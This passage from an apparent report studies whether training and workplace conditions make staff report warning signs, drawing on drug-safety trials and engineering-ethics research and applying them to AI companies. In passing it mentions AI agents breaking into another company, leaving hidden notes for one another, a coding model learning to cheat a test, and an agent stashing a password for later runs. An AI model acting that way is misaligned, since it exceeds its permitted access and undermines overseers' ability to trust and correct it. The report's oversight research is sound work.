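Before the visits, doctors in the four areas made 7.6 reports per 1,000 doctors a year, and the training added about 90 per 1,000. After allowing for earlier differences, the reporting rate was about ten times what it would have been without the visits. The exact multiple is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 27.5), but even the lower end is a far larger effect than any in the phishing trials.

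The trial did not measure false alarms directly, but the published rates suggest that the doctors were not just reporting everything. The drug was a likely cause in about 71% of reports before the training and in about 72% of the additional reports. If the visits had only lowered the doctors' threshold for reporting, that share should have fallen. The share of serious reactions did fall, from 57% to 33%, while the share of unexpected reactions rose from 21% to 31%. Regulators particularly need reports of unexpected reactions because they already know about the others.

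This doesn't prove that the doctors' sensitivity improved. So few doctors were reporting at the start that many clear cases must have gone unreported, and a doctor could report several of them without making a difficult judgment. AI companies may be in the same position if their engineers already see things they think someone should know about but don't mention them. If the engineers have already reported the clear cases, a similar course would mostly add doubtful ones.

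### How the effect fades

The effect in Portugal was strongest in the first four months, though it remained statistically significant for a year. *Effect of An Educational Intervention to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting* (Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment in north-western Spain with group sessions, written material and a reporting form. Reports rose by 65% over eight months, but nearly all of the gain came in the first four months. The yearly rate rose from 28.1 reports per 1,000 doctors to 51.7, then fell to 27.4.

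Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller because Spanish doctors already reported more. That may be part of the explanation, but they could still have improved considerably, since the trained Portuguese doctors had reached nearly 100 per 1,000. Only 54% of the Spanish hospital doctors and 61% of those in primary care took part, which also reduced the measured effect.

Herdeiro, Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues (2012), in *Workshop- and Telephone-Based Interventions to Improve Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting*, compared a practice workshop with a telephone reminder, again in northern Portugal. In the workshop, doctors heard about a real patient and filled in the official form for that case. By telephone, doctors answered questions about whether they had ever suspected a reaction, what made reporting difficult and whether they thought their own role mattered. Over 20 months,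 the doctors assigned to the workshop reported about four times as often as the untrained group. The calls increased reporting only in the first four months.

| Programme | What doctors received | Effect on reports | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figueiras and colleagues, Portugal | One-hour visit | About ten times the expected rate | Strongest for 4 months, significant for 12 |
| Herdeiro and colleagues, Portugal: workshop | Practice at reporting a real case | About four times the rate in the untrained group | More than a year |
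| Herdeiro and colleagues, Portugal: telephone | Questions about reporting | No significant difference over 20 months | First 4 months only |
| Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues, Spain | Group session, written material and form | 65% increase over 8 months | First 4 months only |

The practice in the workshops may well have helped, but the result is probably less certain than the published confidence interval implies. Herdeiro and colleagues give an interval of 3.86 to 4.08, but a group of 438 doctors would normally have to file several thousand reports to produce one that narrow. *Promoting adverse drug reaction reporting* (Ribeiro-Vaz, Santos and Cruz-Correia, 2016) also examined this second round of workshops, using the regional centre's own records, and found no significant change in the trend. However, that analysis had no untrained group, and a real effect among a few hundred doctors could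 be hidden by the reports from the rest of the region.

Reports also rose sharply and then fell in *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, a trial in which one hospital received posters, lectures, online teaching and reminders. During the programme, the odds of a report there were 74 times those at two comparison hospitals. Because only one hospital received the programme, other differences between it and the comparison hospitals could have contributed to this gap.

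*Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024) combined five studies of teaching sessions that came with a reminder card and a reporting form. Reports roughly tripled, although the reviewers had low confidence in the estimate. None of the 15 studies in the full review counted false reports, and neither did the phishing trials. A drug safety centre can handle some weak reports because it looks for patterns across thousands of reports. The extra work would become a problem much sooner for a five-person safety team at an AI company.

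The drug trials are good evidence that teaching can get people to pass on uncertain observations, but weaker evidence that it can get them to confront a superior, as the anaesthetists had to do. A doctor who reports a rash isn't contradicting anybody, and the report goes to an outside body that has no say over the doctor's career. An engineer who reports a strange training run may delay a colleague's project, and the person who receives the report may also be responsible for the launch date.

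### Why suspicions go unreported

Despite these programmes, health professionals report only an estimated 6% to 10% of adverse drug reactions. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 studies of the reasons. These included not knowing what to report or how, or believing that only serious reactions counted (86% of the studies), and putting off the report, forgetting or lacking the time (85%). Some professionals were afraid of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion (45%) or thought it was nearly impossible to be sure that the drug was to blame (34%).

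These percentages are shares of studies, not of respondents. In studies that asked about fear of looking ridiculous, an average of 27% of respondents gave it as a reason. Lack of feedback came up in only 9% of studies, but in those an average of 29% of respondents gave it as a reason. Researchers may have underestimated it because they seldom asked about it. Respondents may also find it easier to say they were busy than to say they were afraid.

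Uncertainty was the main obstacle among British cancer specialists too. In *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*, the most common reason for not reporting every adverse event was difficulty deciding what to report, followed by the time reporting takes. All of these people had reported an event before, so they knew how to do it.

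A course can correct a false belief about the rules in an hour, for example by teaching doctors that a suspicion is enough to report. An AI company's equivalent might be the rule "report any file an agent creates outside its project, even if you think it is harmless". Someone who has seen more cases than the person reading the log would then decide what the file means.

### Psychological safety and the meaning of report counts

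Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for speaking up. Amy Edmondson, a management researcher at Harvard, came to the idea after studying medication errors in eight hospital units in the 1990s. The units with better leadership and working relationships had higher rates of detected errors, although she had expected better teams to make fewer errors.

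Edmondson then sent a research assistant, who did not know which units had high rates, to observe and interview the staff. The units differed greatly in how openly people talked about mistakes. In the open ones, nurses told their manager about an error so that others could learn from it, and in the others they hid errors for fear of blame. The better teams were probably not making more mistakes, but letting more of them come to light. With only eight units, the study cannot show how often this happens, but it does show why a count of reports is hard to read:

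reports = number of warning signs × share of them that people report

A rise in reports may mean that staff are speaking up more or that the company has become more dangerous. Suppose an AI company receives 10 reports one year and 20 the next. If there were 40 warning signs in both years, the share that staff reported rose from a quarter to half. But if the number of signs doubled from 40 to 80, the share stayed at a quarter. A fall in reports is just as ambiguous, and managers who reward teams for a low count may get one because engineers have stopped reporting.

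To tell these cases apart, the company needs to estimate the number of warning signs without relying on staff reports. It could have specialists search a random sample of transcripts. If they find 16 incidents and engineers had reported 4 of them, the reporting rate is about 25%. The specialists will miss some incidents too, so the true rate may be lower, but the company could still usefully compare rates from year to year if the searches were equally thorough.

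Something similar may have happened in the Swedish study of office workers that Robson and colleagues included. Three groups received different kinds of feedback on their working conditions. Their working habits improved on every measure, but all three groups reported more aches and pains than the untrained group. The feedback may not have helped them physically, or it may have made them more aware of discomfort and more willing to report it. The study measured symptoms by questionnaire, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

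Managers can raise psychological safety to some extent. In a field experiment published in 2022, Coutifaris and Grant randomly assigned team leaders to ask their staff for criticism, share criticism they had received, do both or do neither. A year later, psychological safety was higher in teams whose leaders had shared criticism, but asking for it had no lasting effect. Admitting a real fault gives the team some evidence that it is safe to do the same, whereas a manager who only asks for criticism may get a few polite answers and then drop the subject.

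But Coutifaris and Grant measured what people felt, not whether they reported more hazards. Someone can feel comfortable in a team and still not bother to fill in a hazard report. A friendly team leader also can't do much for an engineer who fears retaliation from higher up in the company.

### Practice, a simple channel, feedback and repetition

Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues compared the costs of several ways to get more reports from the same Portuguese region. In the cheapest and most productive, staff from the drug safety centre regularly visited hospital allergy departments and filled in the forms with the doctors, who were not taught anything and only had to check and sign them. Over two years, this produced 321 additional reports from four participating doctors, at about €2 per report. The first round of workshops produced 265 from about 900 health professionals, at about €20 per report.

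Allergy specialists see far more drug reactions than most doctors do, so the comparison makes the visits look more effective than they were. An AI company could still easily copy the idea by having a member of its safety team meet each training team for half an hour a week, ask what had looked odd and write the reports. Engineers would not have to decide whether an observation was worth filling in a form, and the interviewer would hear if several teams had noticed the same oddity.

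Putting a link to the form in patients' electronic records was much less effective per doctor. It brought in 136 additional reports from hospitals with about 15,000 staff, and the change in the trend was not statistically significant. But the link had no running costs, so each report cost less than one from a workshop. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes electronic tools as passive facilitators of reporting, and teaching and reminders as active promoters. The phishing evidence fits that distinction, since most employees never used a button that made reporting quick.

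Practice seems to help most when it covers the exact task people will have to do. The doctors in Herdeiro's study filled in the real form, so they had already done the awkward part once when they next suspected a reaction. The anaesthetists in Raemer's study also practised, but for less than an hour, and they then had to contradict a particular person under pressure. An AI company could rehearse the simpler task of filing a report by giving engineers an ambiguous transcript and having them send an actual report to the team that would receive it, which would also show whether anybody answered.

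Engineers will keep reporting only if someone replies. Someone who reports ten oddities and hears nothing may reasonably conclude that nobody reads the reports. The reply can be short, such as "this was a temporary file, but please keep sending these". The engineer also learns from it what a harmless case looks like, which people need to know to improve their sensitivity.

The fading effects in Portugal and Spain suggest that a company should repeat the training after a few months, but repeating the same session may achieve little. Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues calculate that reports from the second round of workshops cost €124 each, six times as much as those from the first. Staff at most of the institutions were less receptive the second time because they felt they already knew the subject. Repeated training worked better in one trial that Robson and colleagues reviewed. Nursing students who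 attended seven sessions on skin care over three years had healthier skin than students who received only a leaflet, with a *d* of 0.60, one of the few sizeable health effects in the review. Those sessions included group problem-solving and individual feedback on practice, so they offered more than the same lecture repeated.

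## What studies of engineers and machine-learning practitioners show

None of the studies of engineers discussed here measured whether training makes engineers more likely to report odd behaviour by a model. By contrast, researchers in northern Portugal could count doctors' reports of suspicions, and doctors made far more of them after a one-hour visit. The closest evidence for engineers is an experiment in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020), which tested the effect of a document, rather than a course, on 23 machine-learning engineers. The other evidence comes from surveys, hypothetical dilemmas and interviews, and most of it concerns ethical problems in general.

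### Engineers who learned about public welfare in class

For *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), Cech and Finelli asked a representative sample of practising engineers in the United States where they had learned about their responsibility for public welfare, which includes the health and safety of anyone their work affects. Engineers who had learned about it in engineering classes were more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on an issue that concerned them. Both associations were much weaker for training at work, in professional societies or elsewhere in college.

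*Are tomorrows engineers ready to face AI* (Stuff, 2024), an article Cech co-wrote, describes a study of more than 500 engineers. Those who had received formal training during their education were 30% more likely than untrained engineers to have noticed an ethical issue, and 52% more likely to have taken action. These figures are relative, so if 20% of untrained engineers had noticed an issue, for example, 26% of trained ones would have.

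Much of the difference in action may arise because trained engineers were more likely to notice issues, since people can act only on what they notice. If both figures describe all the engineers surveyed, trained engineers who had noticed an issue were only about 17% more likely to act than untrained engineers who had noticed one (1.52 / 1.30 ≈ 1.17).

Nobody checked whether the issues were real, so the survey, like the phishing trials, cannot separate sensitivity from threshold. Memory may also exaggerate the link, because someone who has faced an ethical problem at work has more reason to remember an ethics lecture from ten years earlier. The training was also not randomly assigned, so engineers who already cared about public welfare may have chosen courses that covered it.

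An earlier study by Cech, which the Stuff article also describes, followed 326 engineering students from four American colleges. During their degrees, they became less concerned about their ethical responsibilities and the public consequences of technology, and their concern did not recover after they started work. That seems to conflict with the survey, but both results could be right if ethics teaching helps and few students get much of it. In University of Michigan's *Educating People-First Engineers*, Cech says that only about a third of employed engineers had this training in their undergraduate engineering programmes.

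The weak result for workplace training is more worrying for AI companies, because that is the kind they would provide. According to *Left on their Own*, a paper on engineering students and AI, 46% of the engineers had received ethics training at work, but the training did not significantly increase their awareness of their responsibilities. Cech suggests that companies have reasons to avoid training that would lead engineers to question the work. Making a class count towards an engineering degree, by contrast, shows students that the subject matters.

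A simpler possibility is that most workplace training is short and dull. *A graduate-level course module to introduce electrical engineering master's students* (Davis, Finelli and Cech, 2022) quotes a student who saw the compulsory ethics and security modules in their internships as something they "had to do". A survey that counts both a ten-minute module and a full day of practice as "workplace training" cannot show whether the practice would work.

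### A boss who falsifies data

In a smaller 2022 study, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, Cech, Finelli and two colleagues gave engineers a dilemma instead of asking about their past. They recruited 120 employed engineers through an online work platform. Each engineer imagined working on a phone camera and discovering that their boss was falsifying data, which nobody else knew. The researchers randomly varied whether the data concerned toxic materials, how well the camera recognised different skin tones, access for disabled people, or reports of sexual harassment in the team.

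The engineers then rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows how many points higher or lower engineers rated each statement if they remembered each kind of undergraduate teaching, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as gender and years since graduation. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Statement | Taught about ethical responsibilities | Taught about public welfare | Taught about effects on society |
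|---|---|---|---|
| This issue is irrelevant to my work | −1.00* | −0.86* | −0.76* |
| This happens all the time in organisations | −0.42 | −0.53 | −0.55* |
| Reporting it would be outside my comfort zone | −0.14 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| My colleagues might respect me less if I reported it | −0.03 | −0.50 | −0.14 |

The top row is fairly convincing. Engineers who remembered the teaching were more likely to think that the falsified data was their business, which is part of interpreting a warning sign. None of the six differences in the two rows about reporting is significant, although most are in the hoped-for direction. Cech and Finelli nevertheless conclude that training is directly related to being comfortable with reporting, which goes further than their results. They also conclude that it is related to recognising ethical dilemmas, but the scenario told the engineers that the boss was falsifying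 data, whereas an engineer looking at an odd log would have to recognise the problem without being told.

Only 19% of the sample, or about 23 people, remembered any teaching about public welfare, so the study could easily have missed a real effect on reporting. People who care about ethics may also be both more likely to remember the teaching and more willing to speak up, which could make the teaching appear to affect reporting even if it didn't.

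The researchers did randomly assign the type of problem. Engineers who read about harassment reports rated reporting as 0.97 points further outside their comfort zone than those who read about toxic materials, and those who read about access for disabled people rated it 0.64 points further. Both differences are larger than any between trained and untrained engineers on that question. Similarly, an AI engineer may find it easy to report a fault in a grader but much harder to report that a colleague's training run is teaching a model to cheat, even if the same strange score prompted both reports.

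### Showing developers a code of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports a randomized experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The researchers asked participants to imagine that they had just become lead developer at a company. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the code of ethics of the ACM, a large professional association for computing, and saw a short version of the code. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

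Everyone then decided what to do in 11 situations, most of them adapted from real questions on a forum for programmers. The code made no significant difference to any decision, among students or professionals. For the students, the researchers could check who had spent time on the page with the code, and the result was the same when they excluded the two who had not.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. One situation concerned the responsibility to report a problem. The published counts label its two answers only as A and B, but A was more common among people who had seen the code, both for students (79% against 68%) and for professionals (71% against 59%). For both groups combined, a rough calculation puts the true difference between a fall of 2 percentage points and a rise of 26. Because this situation was picked out of 11 after the results were known, the difference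 is only a reason to run a larger study. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, which would have made any effect of the code look smaller.

Knowing about a real scandal was more strongly associated with people's decisions. One situation resembled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions only when they detected an official test. None of the 19 students who afterwards mentioned recognising the story had been willing to build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Of the 105 professionals, 42 had been willing, and only one of the 105 mentioned the scandal.

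McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see parallels between their own decisions and notorious cases. The idea is sensible, but students who follow news about corporate fraud may differ from their classmates in other ways. The invented situation was also very similar to the real one, whereas the next warning sign at an AI company may look nothing like the last. Recognizing a warning sign may not be enough either, since software engineers at Volkswagen objected to their managers but did not take their concerns to the authorities.

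### A document that came with the data

Boyd's experiment is closer to the work of AI engineers. The participants planned a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops, which wanted to identify repeat offenders and detect suspicious behaviour. They had about 25 minutes and thought aloud as they worked. Boyd had chosen the sample photographs so that 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. A system trained on such pictures may well make more mistakes with women and people who aren't white, and a mistake here could mean accusing an innocent shopper.

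Eleven engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, a plain-language document that explains where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it should be used for. The other 12 had only the photographs and the task description. Boyd interviewed each engineer afterwards, starting with general questions about the plan and asking only at the end whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

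| When the engineer first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without |
|---|---|---|
| While working | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Of the engineers with a datasheet, 64% raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a difference at least this large would appear in about 22% of such experiments even if the datasheet had no effect. The datasheet also named some of the problems itself, acknowledging that the photographs showed mostly white men and that the people in them might not have agreed to this use. Still, of the seven engineers with a datasheet who raised an issue, only four were reading it when they first did so.

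The bottom half of the table shows that all but one of the 23 engineers eventually named an ethical issue, seven of them only after a direct question. Most of them evidently knew enough to see a problem. They may have thought it was not part of the task or not worth mentioning, and a course on bias in face recognition would have taught them little new. But a direct question also encourages people to think of something to say, so some of the seven may not have noticed anything until Boyd asked.

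The experiment took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were heavily covered in the news. Boyd acknowledges that this may have made such issues easier to notice. When a team at OpenAI first saw AI agents leaving notes for one another, in May 2026, the behavior had received no comparable publicity.

The recordings also show people using the same document differently. One engineer took the datasheet's existence as a sign that someone had probably discussed the concerns already, but still went on to read it critically. Another joked about not caring through several sections, then grew uncomfortable on reaching the answer stating that nobody had analysed the system's possible impact on the people in the photographs. Documentation can therefore reassure some readers as well as alert them, much as the training page in the trial by Lain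 and colleagues made some employees feel protected.

Engineers also set different thresholds because they thought about different victims. One asked whether saving a $500 ring was worth the risk to a wrongly accused customer's life. Another preferred false alarms to missed thieves, because a missed thief would cost the shop more. Neither had misunderstood the technology, so training on how a system fails would not settle this disagreement. The company has to decide which mistakes it most wants to avoid.

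A larger trial would not be hard to run. If the true rates matched those Boyd observed, a trial with about 42 engineers in each group would have an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Large AI companies could find that many volunteers. The trial would also need some harmless datasets, because Boyd gave everyone a task with serious problems and so could not count false alarms.

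### Charts that people trusted too much

In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied what data scientists conclude from interpretability tools, which are meant to explain a model by showing how much each piece of information contributes to its predictions. They observed 11 data scientists using the tools and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

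The researchers had put faults into the data they gave participants. In one case they replaced some people's ages with 38, the average, and the tool's chart then showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age. The jump could mean that the data was faulty or that people really do earn more at 38, and someone who trusts the chart can easily make up a reason why they would. But incomes are unlikely to jump at 38 and drop back at 39, and counting how many people of each age are in the data would take a minute.

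In July 2026, Anthropic's staff faced a similar temptation and relied too heavily on their models' written reasoning about the break-ins. When a tool or model gives a clear explanation, engineers may stop investigating too early. They could practise on examples in which the explanation is wrong, to learn to check it against the underlying records. Kaur and colleagues did not test any such training.

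### Alerts that engineers switch off

Many engineers rely on automatic alerts to notice problems. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who ran machine-learning products, including chatbots and self-driving cars. At several companies, one engineer was on call for each model, for a week or two at a time. Engineers put every fault into a shared queue, which often held more than they could deal with promptly.

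*We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later version of the research, reports that engineers often set an alert for every prediction and every feature (each kind of information a model uses). This produced so many false alarms that engineers grew tired of them and silenced alerts, so they risked missing real drops in performance.

Even alerts that rarely give false alarms can produce this result. Suppose a model uses 300 features, and the alert on each gives a false alarm once in 100 days. The engineer on call will get about three false alarms a day, or 21 a week. Silencing the alerts reduces both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate to zero.

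Better thresholds would help, but one engineer told Shankar and colleagues that "no one knows how to set those predicate values", meaning the levels that trigger an alert. The engineers typically wanted an alert when performance dropped. Such an alert would not go off if a coding model's score jumped overnight from 61 to 88, even if the model had learned to cheat.

The engineers also had good ways to restore a product without finding out what was wrong. They retrained models every day, went back to an older version, or added a filter to block bad answers. These fixes are reasonable for a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours, but when an agent behaves dangerously, they can hide the only evidence and leave the cause in place, as happened when OpenAI rebuilt its server in July 2026.

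Some of the companies had simple habits that made odd behaviour harder to ignore. In one, three people met every week to review each failed prediction. In another, the team first released a chatbot to a small share of users and watched what happened. A product manager could report an ambiguous sign directly to engineers who could act on it, with a short message saying that an output was "kind of weird" and suggesting a rule against it.

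These interviews are at least four years old, but alerts are still a problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of research papers and practitioners' own writing, lists poor alerts and badly chosen thresholds among the challenges. According to the review, the decisions a team makes when it first sets up monitoring affect whether later alerts are useful or simply wear people out. An engineer who inherits a badly configured system may therefore gain little from a course on taking alerts seriously.

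Engineers may also lack the records they need to investigate a warning sign. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) cites earlier interviews with 20 practitioners about mismatches between the parts of machine-learning systems. For systems already in use, the most prominent mismatch was a lack of measurements, logs and user feedback for finding and correcting errors.

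Research on monitoring deals largely with whether a product keeps working as intended. Supervising an agent is harder in some ways, because the transcript of a successful task can still contain a worrying action. For example, an agent might save a password where a later run could find it, and no single metric would drop as a result.

### What engineering students would do with a concern

For *Left on their Own*, researchers interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering at a large public university in spring 2022 and spring 2023. Most were worried about AI, and more than half felt unprepared to deal with an ethical problem at work. About two thirds wanted more training. Some of the others saw no need for it, and one said that paying for an ethics class would make them "furious".

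Many of the students knew whom to tell first, usually a manager, but were much less sure what to do if the manager dismissed the concern. One trusted the managers at a current employer but was probably not equipped to go further if they were unreceptive. Another replied to the researchers, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" An AI company could solve this problem with a single page naming the next two people to contact.

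Only about 12% of the invited students took part, and all attended one university. The invitation described a study of engineering education and the profession, without mentioning ethics in particular, which makes it less likely that only the most concerned students volunteered. But the interviews show how prepared students felt, and people often misjudge how they would behave, so students who felt ready may not have been.

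Davis and colleagues asked students on a short course to describe a real occasion when more training would have helped. One had heard co-workers discuss something unethical and told no manager, assuming somebody would sort it out. Nobody did, and it became a huge problem for the company. This is the bystander problem that Latané and Darley described. Several students said they wanted to learn how to escalate a conflict appropriately.

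In *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs*, Cech and Finelli (2025) tried to teach this with a longer course that met two hours a week for seven weeks. The 16 students learned about professional responsibilities, obstacles to speaking up and legal protections for whistleblowers, and planned how they would respond to several invented cases.

After the course, the students were significantly more worried about the effects of technology on Americans' privacy and security. In anonymous comments, some wrote that they now knew their options and felt able to speak up. The study had no comparison group, and nobody has reported whether the students later acted differently at work. Cech and Finelli suspect their results understate the course's potential effect, because students who chose it probably cared about the subject already and had less room to change. It is equally possible that interested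 students learn more from such a course than reluctant ones would.

For their main practical exercise, the students wrote newspaper opinion pieces about engineering issues that concerned them. This may prepare them well for a public dispute, but an engineer who finds an unexplained file in a log first needs to write a short, clear message to a colleague who can investigate.

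## What discourages reporting inside AI companies

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

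These two had noticed a problem, judged it serious and escalated it, so a course on speaking up would have taught them little. The weak step came after the escalation.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same article, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, but acknowledged that it needs to improve faster. The journalists saw the employees' messages, but the public has not, so it is hard to judge how specific they were. Since OpenAI's automated monitors were not running on the tests that led to the intrusion, the employees seem to have been right about the general problem, whether or not they had those tests in mind.

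### Deadlines and rewards

An approaching deadline makes it harder to look into an ambiguous sign. If an engineer finds a strange file three weeks before a release, a colleague can spend two days on it without much trouble. If the engineer finds it the day before, the same two days delay the launch, and the engineer has to justify the delay to everyone who was waiting, even though the file is no less likely to be dangerous.

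David Robinson, who spent three and a half years at OpenAI, thinks this pressure is now part of how the company works. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning in October. He called the company's culture "broken" in an essay for The Atlantic, according to 650 KENI's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hardworking people who try to make good choices. If he is right about them, training individuals better would not solve the problem. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and layers of backup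 are meant to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

Robinson knew OpenAI's launches unusually well, but his view is one person's judgement. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in research and testing, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Constantin also reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had failed the company's own safety tests. So OpenAI can put safety ahead of a release date, at least when a model fails a test with a set pass mark. When the warning sign is a strange file, no such threshold exists, so someone has to argue that it is worth a delay.

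Research in other industries suggests that time pressure affects reporting as well as safety. In a survey of copper miners that Probst and Graso published in 2013, those who felt more pressure to produce had more accidents and left more of them unreported. The survey collected data at only one point in time, so it cannot prove that the pressure caused the underreporting. For example, a badly run mine might both set impossible targets and punish people who report accidents.

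Rewards also discourage reporting, though more slowly than deadlines do. An engineer who improves a model's score has a number to show at the next promotion review, while one who spends a week finding out that an odd result was harmless has nothing comparable, even if the check was sensible. When a coding model's score jumps from 61 to 88 overnight, reporting the jump as suspicious may take away a team's best result of the year.

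Three studies of practitioners, all from before the current generation of AI agents, found incentives of this kind. For a 2021 paper, Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 people who built AI systems for uses such as health care and farming in India, Africa and the United States. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a neglected fault in the data causes trouble much later. Interviewees said they got recognition for building models but not for careful work on data. Early signs of a cascade were often hard to see, and the damage surfaced only after launch.

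In 2021, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on making AI more responsible in industry. Many described unclear accountability and performance measures that did not count their work. Their companies tended to act after outside pressure, such as bad press, rather than when staff first saw a problem. In 2023, Ali and colleagues found similar obstacles among technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches and to translate their concerns into the metrics managers used. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they relied on, so an engineer who knew whom to tell about an odd log might no longer know a few months later.

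All three studies used interviews, and people who take part in research on responsible AI may be more frustrated than their colleagues. The studies also dealt mostly with unfairness and poor data. A company clearly wants to know if its agents are breaking into other firms, but when an engineer is deciding whether to report an ambiguous sign, it looks much more like these everyday problems than like a break-in.

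### Shares and confidentiality

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares or share options, whose value depends on the company's success. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing that could value it at almost $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. Anthropic has since gone public.

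An engineer who owns $2 million in company shares would lose $20,000 if a delayed launch lowered the share price by 1%. That is a real incentive not to report a warning sign, but a report about one odd log will rarely delay a launch by itself, and a disaster would cost shareholders much more than a delay. The incentive is probably stronger for the executives who decide whether to postpone a release, since they usually own more shares and have to answer to investors.

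Contracts can discourage reporting more directly. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

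Those terms restricted what people could say publicly after leaving, so they did not stop anyone from telling a manager about a strange transcript. They may have discouraged it indirectly, because employees who expect to need the company's goodwill when they leave have a reason to avoid becoming known as difficult. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of very advanced AI were being "increasingly marginalized" at OpenAI. The company did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

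### Fear and futility

In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken set out a theory of why organisations fall silent about problems that many of their members can see. They argue that managers, like most people, dislike criticism, and may also believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers with such beliefs tend to centralise decisions and give staff few ways to report bad news. Their staff compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous and pointless.

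Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin followed this up with interviews of 40 employees in several industries, published in 2003. Of these, 85% recalled at least one important concern they had felt unable to raise with a boss. The most common reason was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. About a quarter said raising the concern would have made no difference. A sample of 40 cannot give precise figures for AI companies, but larger reviews of why doctors don't report drug reactions found both reasons too.

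Detert and Edmondson found in 2011 that employees also follow unspoken rules about when speaking up is acceptable. These include not raising a problem without solid data or a solution, not embarrassing the boss in public, and not going over the boss's head. The rule about solid data is particularly harmful here because hardly any ambiguous warning sign would meet it.

Fear and futility affect how sure an engineer needs to be before reporting. In a simple model, an engineer reports a sign when

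p × q × B > C

where p is the probability that the sign is dangerous, q is the chance that the company would act on the report, B is the value that the engineer places on preventing the harm, and C is what reporting costs them personally. Dividing by q and B gives the lowest probability at which they will report:

p* = C / (q × B)

The table measures B and C in hours of the engineer's own time. The numbers are invented, and B is 1,000 throughout.

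| Workplace | C | q | Lowest probability at which the engineer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting is safe, and managers often act | 5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Reporting is safe but usually pointless | 5 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Managers often act, but reporting is risky | 50 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Reporting is risky and usually pointless | 50 | 0.05 | 100% |

In the last workplace, the engineer reports only when certain, so ambiguous signs go unreported. Real people also speak up out of duty, whatever they expect to happen, so the model probably exaggerates how silent such a workplace would be. But it does show why reducing only the fear of reporting, or only the belief that reporting is futile, may leave most suspicions unreported.

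Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, and reported in 2023 that even relatively powerful engineers often could not get those concerns resolved. The engineers' reasons for holding back included money and immigration status. In the United States, a foreign engineer on the usual skilled-worker visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave. Such an engineer can have a great deal to lose by reporting a concern, however good their training.

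A 2010 study of corporate fraud in the United States by Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that 82% of the named employees who exposed a fraud had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. These employees had accused their employers of crimes, often publicly. An engineer who asks a colleague about an odd file faces far less risk, but may not know at the start how serious the matter will become.

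### The three dismissals at OpenAI

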